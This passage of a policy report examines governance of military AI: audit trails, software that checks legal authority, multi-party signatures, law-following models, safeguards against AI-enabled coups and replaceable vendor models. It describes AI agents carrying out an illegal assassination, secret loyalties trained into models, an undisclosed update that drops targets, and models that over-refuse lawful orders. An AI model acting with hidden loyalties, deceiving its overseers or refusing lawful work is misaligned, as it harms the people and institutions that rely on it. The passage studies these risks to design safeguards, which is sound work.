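The principles have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo and are not a Department instruction, KJZZ reported. Kane and Chaudhry make a similar criticism of NSPM-11, which requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable but does not name an office responsible for this or fund the work.

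Even a well-staffed office would need to know which systems exist. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's list of its AI activities left out classified ones, which probably include many of the systems that most need an audit trail. The Pentagon may have improved the list since then.

### AULA and authority that software can check

Most audit trails record a decision after someone makes it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), software that checks an AI agent's legal authority before each action.

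According to the AULA proposal, existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly gave it the authority to act. Under AULA, an independent registry would list each AI system and link it to one or more identified people or organisations. The agent's authority would come from "smart legal instruments", legal documents with parts that a computer can evaluate. When the agent tried to act, the software would check these documents and the law in force at that moment, then return a verdict and keep a record. Whoever gave the authority could withdraw it.

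Blycha and colleagues suggest that a military mission plan could be one of these documents. In the vehicle example, the plan might contain the 500-metre limit, the list of permitted targets and the name of the officer responsible. If an agent proposed a strike 200 metres from the hospital, the software would refuse and record the refusal. It would also record which version of the order applied at the time, so an auditor would not have to work that out later.

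This would work best for rules that a computer can calculate. Distance, time and the identity of an approving officer are fairly easy to check. A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to check, because software might need another AI model to interpret those words, and that model's answer would also need an audit.

AULA might not have saved the school in Minab. If the mission plan had allowed strikes on Revolutionary Guard facilities, the software would have looked up the site, found that label and approved the strike, leaving a complete record of an attack on the wrong target. It could have helped only if the plan had also set a maximum age for the intelligence, so that seven-year-old images failed the check.

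The proposal is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list defence use among its limits. They leave open how to test it in practice and which kinds of attack it must withstand. An enemy or a dishonest insider who altered the registry might be able to give an agent false authority.

### Secrecy and speed

There are good reasons to limit these records. An enemy who obtained a complete targeting log would learn what American forces can see, which sources they trust and where they make mistakes. Keeping all the records together would make them a valuable target for theft. Officers who expect investigators to read every word may also write less honestly or give sensitive orders by phone.

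But keeping a record and publishing it are separate decisions. A hash lets an outside body hold proof that a log existed on a certain date without seeing its contents, provided each entry also includes some random characters. Without them, someone could guess a short entry, calculate its hash and see whether it matched. The log can stay on a classified network, where auditors with security clearance can read it. The evidence would survive, though the public might have to wait decades to see it, as it did with the nuclear instructions.

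The argument from speed is weaker for most strikes. Software can store prompts, outputs and version numbers without extra work by the user, so only writing down the human's reasons takes time. Shyam Sankar's figures, given earlier, imply that staff time per strike has fallen from about four hours to fourteen seconds. Spending another minute to record the reason would raise that to about 75 seconds, so the military could have a reason on file for every target and still keep nearly all the time it has saved.

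A minute is too long when missiles are approaching a ship. In such cases, the system could record the events automatically and the crew could add their reasons afterwards.

Officials can also use secrecy to choose when the public learns about a mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the Minab strike. By September, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. It does not appear to have released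 the report by early December.

The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate version also seeks to compel the report's release. The Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it can delay the House deadline. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike, with an interim report if the investigators needed longer, would prevent this.

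## Designs that stop one party from deciding alone

Audit records usually show who gave an instruction only after people have acted on it. Some researchers want to build the division of authority into the AI system itself, so that no official, commander or company could make certain decisions alone. Most of these designs exist only on paper or in small technical tests.

### Signatures from several people

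Under multi-party authorisation, a change to a model's governing instructions takes effect only if a set number of designated people sign it. A military command might give signing keys to a civilian official, a commander and an independent reviewer, and require any two of them to sign.

*Governable AI* (2025) describes how the signing could work. Each signatory has a private key, a secret number stored on a chip in a USB device. When a signatory approves new rules, their computer calculates a hash of the rules, and the chip uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. The AI system then calculates the hash again and checks the signature against it with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone has changed a word since the signing, the check fails and the rules do not load. The designers can choose how many authorised people must sign.

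Requiring several people to approve a decision works only if each person keeps their own key, as with the coded locks on nuclear weapons. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes signatures for decisions about halted AI agents and counts each person once, however often they sign. It acknowledges that a signature proves who approved a decision but does not stop someone with a valid key from approving a malicious one.

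Requiring more signatures makes a bad change less likely to be approved, but it also makes it harder to approve any change quickly. Suppose each of three signatories is reachable at short notice 90 percent of the time, and each would wrongly approve a bad change 10 percent of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance that enough people are reachable | Chance that a bad change passes if all three are asked |
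|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Two signatures come out better in these made-up figures, but the calculation treats the three people's decisions as independent. In the Pentagon, the commander and the civilian official both answer to the Secretary, who could tell them both to sign. The reviewer adds real protection only if the Secretary cannot dismiss them or give them orders.

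Checking extra signatures takes computers little time. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) tested a similar scheme for installing new software on robots, with the manufacturer, the customer and a regulator as possible signatories. Checking three signatures for each of 1,000 software packages took 2.46 times as long as checking one. Finding three people and giving them time to think would take far longer. As of April, *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who authorised an AI agent, still required people to approve one after another, though its designers planned to let several sign at once.

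Requiring everyone to sign can also block new restrictions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers requiring a few major states to unanimously approve rules built into AI chips. Any state could veto a change, which would make the rules hard to abuse. But a new restriction would pass only if even the state most willing to take risks agreed to it. In a military command, one careless signatory could likewise stop the others from tightening a dangerous instruction. The command could require two signatures to loosen a rule but only one to tighten it. The tighter rule would need to expire after a few hours, or one person could disable the system in the middle of a battle.

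### Models that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes government work should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a separate analysis, traces the idea to the law of agency, under which a person who breaks the law for an employer is still responsible for it.

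In a hypothetical by O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A soldier would have had a legal duty to disobey the order. Soldiers and officials can also go to prison for carrying out a crime, whereas an article in Lawfare points out that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment.

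The agent would look up the relevant law, reason about it in ordinary language and consult human lawyers on hard cases, so developers would not have to translate the law into computer code. This approach has become more realistic. By spring 2025 an OpenAI model was earning several A+ grades on law school exams, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, and models have improved much since.

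O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the government test each agent before giving it a sensitive job and reject any that score too low. They prefer this to relying on lawsuits afterwards, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. They do not expect an agent to obey every law perfectly, and they consider obeying the Constitution and laws against murder much more important than obeying laws against jaywalking.

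Human refusals are not very dependable either. Ghiotto (2025) argues that military officers are poorly placed to judge whether a president's order is legal and face serious consequences if they get it wrong. They therefore have an incentive to obey any order that comes with a legal justification. An AI agent has no career to lose, but officials can retrain or replace it without a hearing.

### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

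Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who try to seize power have usually needed help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work instead.

The report describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to help that person take power. Or a small group could keep the most capable models for itself.

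The report recommends several safeguards because no single one covers all three dangers. Developers would write rules against such uses into their models' specifications and government contracts, including a rule that AI systems follow the law. Independent teams would try to make the models break these rules. Auditors would search the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. Security measures would have to work even against the developer's own senior executives. Several independent groups would have access to the most advanced capabilities. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

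This plan covers the training process, which signatures on a finished model do not. But it requires developers to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets, and a skilled developer might still train a loyalty into the model without the auditors noticing.

### Replaceable models and advisory output

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, respond to the Anthropic dispute with a design that protects the state from its suppliers. They use "decision sovereignty" to mean that the state controls how outputs may be used, which model handles each task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval.

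They worry about a supplier's power over refusals, updates and withdrawal. They also worry that the supplier could hide the reasons for a refusal, and that staff might gradually stop asking for things the model tends to refuse.

In this design, a request passes through six layers. The first labels incoming data with its source and reliability. In the second, one or more models produce summaries or options in a standard format, so engineers can replace a model without rebuilding everything else. The third is state-owned software that chooses between models, checks their confidence and sends unclear cases to people. The fourth applies the government's own rules. In the fifth, an authorised person decides whether to act, and the model can never trigger a strike itself. The sixth keeps records and allows a quick return to an earlier version.

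Wei and Shu recommend that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should be able to stop a system, freeze it or return it to an earlier version. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies already make the models it uses easier to replace.

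Wei and Shu report no experiments and withhold their design's internal methods as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily test it. The design also relies on people to question the model's advice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially when they are short of time or unsure whether they have authority to intervene. Wei and Shu agree that a "human in the loop" is not enough. Their design would let staff reject an output without disrupting work, and would show them which model, data and rules produced it.

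### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how the designs differ. In the first, a command is hunting missile launchers near a town, and its instructions tell the model to ignore refrigerated trucks and anything within 500 metres of the hospital.

In the first case, the enemy starts firing missiles from refrigerated trucks at 2 a.m. The commander wants the model to include the trucks immediately, and her lawyer confirms this is lawful. The civilian official, one of the three signatories, is on a flight with no secure connection.

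In the second, the President orders a strike on the hospital to punish the town, and tells the command to remove the 500-metre rule.

In the third, the developer delivers an update that it describes as a speed improvement. The developer does not mention that the update also makes the model leave vehicles near houses off the list.

| Design | Trucks: urgent lawful order | Hospital: unlawful order | Update: undisclosed change |
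|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three signatures | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if the commander and official both sign | Gets through if two people sign the update |
| All three signatures | Blocked until the official lands | Blocked if anyone refuses | Gets through if all three sign the update |
| Law-following model | Probably goes ahead | Probably refused, until someone replaces the model | Probably missed |
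| Coup report's safeguards | Probably goes ahead | Probably refused by every supplier's model | Auditors may find it before use |
| Decision sovereignty | Goes ahead | Goes ahead if staff obey | May get through, but staff can reverse it |

The missing official matters only in the design that requires all three signatures, although decision sovereignty still needs someone with authority to approve the strike. A law-following model has to recognise that a truck that carried food yesterday can be a lawful target today. If it is too cautious, it will refuse to strike the truck. According to the workshop proceedings, a weapon that wrongly refuses a lawful target could endanger the troops who rely on it.

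Requiring two signatures offers little protection if the President can order two of the signatories to sign. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) suggests a more flexible rule for approving changes. The system rejects a change if anyone with a veto objects or too many others do. It approves a change that has enough approvals and no veto, and escalates everything else. More dangerous changes need more approvals.

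If the reviewer had a veto, they could block the President's order even if the commander and the official signed it. But the order would take effect unless the reviewer objected, so the President could wait until the reviewer was on a plane. Requiring the reviewer's signature for any change to protected sites would prevent this. The delay would rarely matter, because few lawful emergencies require a command to remove a hospital's protection within minutes.

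If the President ordered an attack on a hospital to punish civilians, a law-following model should refuse to plan it. But the President could claim that the enemy had a headquarters under the hospital. Hospitals can lose their protection under the laws of war if the enemy uses them to fight, so the model would have to judge the evidence as well as the law. An officer could also ask the model to analyse a set of coordinates without mentioning the hospital.

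The coup report's safeguards would make it harder to replace a model that refused, because every supplier's model would have to follow the law. But if one supplier ignored this rule, the President could use that supplier's model. The report's limit on how many systems one person can direct would not help, since a single strike needs very few systems.

Decision sovereignty does worst here because it gives the state control over refusals. Wei and Shu would send high-consequence cases to more senior people, but in this case the most senior person gave the order. Their design also conflicts with law-following AI, because making models replaceable protects the state from a supplier but also lets a President discard a model that refuses to commit a crime. A command could reduce the conflict by requiring the reviewer to sign off before anyone replaces a model or weakens its refusals.

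None of these designs would stop a pilot from bombing the hospital without using the AI system.

Signatures would prevent the developer from secretly installing a new version of the model, but they would not reveal what that version does. The signatories would have approved the file believing that it only made the model faster.

A law-following model would probably not detect the change either, since leaving a vehicle off a list is not usually illegal. The tests would catch it only if they included lawful requests about vehicles near houses. The coup report's auditors might find examples in the training data that taught the model to omit such vehicles, though they would mainly be looking for secret loyalties.

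Under decision sovereignty, staff could keep the old version until they had tested the new one. They could also run another supplier's model alongside it and investigate if the two suddenly disagreed about vehicles near houses. After the update, they could still go back to the old version, but only if someone noticed that launchers were missing from the list.

### Who decides what an unclear law means

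A law-following model has to decide what to do when lawyers disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a model relying on its own judgment might reach very unusual legal conclusions and act on them. They lean toward having the model predict how a court would rule, assuming that nobody bribes the judges, hides evidence or grants a pardon. But many legal questions inside the executive never reach a court.

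The President can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require a model to reject such an interpretation. If Congress could not, a President might get the model to treat the hospital strike as lawful by having government lawyers write a memo.

If courts have the final word, one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, even if the ruling is wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

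The laws of war are particularly difficult because commanders must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and the workshop proceedings note that no formula can settle this. A sensible compromise is to train models to refuse clear crimes and send uncertain cases to people. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a proposal from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI could stop helping either side in a constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. Withdrawing the AI could still help one side, for example if the other depended more heavily on it.

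Requiring AI to follow the law is also too weak a limit where the law is out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when done by people but harmful when done by AI at great speed or scale. A law-following model might therefore carry out the lawful mass profiling that Anthropic feared.

### Whether refusals give developers too much power

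Critics can argue that training a model to refuse orders gives its unelected developer power over the military. Supporters of law-following AI reply that the model would enforce laws passed by elected legislatures, not the company's own values. This is a good answer about where the rules come from, but the developer still influences how the model interprets them. For example, a company could train a model to treat almost every strike near a town as unlawful and describe this as legal compliance.

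Independent tests before deployment would reduce this risk if they included both lawful orders the model should carry out and unlawful ones it should refuse. Congress could also decide which laws the model must follow. That would help developers, because the Pentagon would find it harder to designate a company a supply chain risk for refusals the law required.

Developers can also divide power among their own staff. *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI* proposes a seven-person body that would review a company's government contracts, including the most sensitive ones before the company signs them. Four members would come from AI research, two from the company's public-sector business and one from outside. Management would have to give affected employees 30 days' notice before changing the body's powers. The body could stop a sales team from agreeing to a dangerous contract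 on its own. But the company's chief scientist would appoint all seven members, so the body would offer limited protection against the company's leaders.

### Routine signatures and deadly delays

People who have to sign too often may stop reading what they approve. At the Iran campaign's rate of about 340 strikes a day, even one minute per signature would take each signatory nearly six hours a day, and most would probably start approving whatever appeared on the screen.

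Supporters can answer that signatures should be required for changes to the rules, not for individual strikes. A command might make only a few such changes a day, and *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* would require more approvals only when the risk is higher. Inspectors could occasionally submit a deliberately faulty change to see whether anyone notices. These measures should help, but an instruction that passes a careful review can still lead to hundreds of bad strikes if nobody checks how the model applies it.

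Delay is a more serious objection. In the truck case, missiles may kill people while the command waits for a signature. A command can prepare by naming deputies for each signatory and agreeing on emergency rules in advance, much as Eisenhower did for nuclear weapons. For example, the commander could add the trucks on her own authority, but the change would expire after two hours unless a second person signed. She could not use this power to remove the hospital's protection.

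Safeguards can also delay the adoption of useful AI. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, since rival countries may not wait for similar tests. They reply that requiring agents to follow the law is less restrictive than banning them from government work. They also believe the tests can be fast enough, though they have not yet designed the tests. Unless the Pentagon relaxed its 30-day deadline for adopting new models, the tests would have to fit within it.
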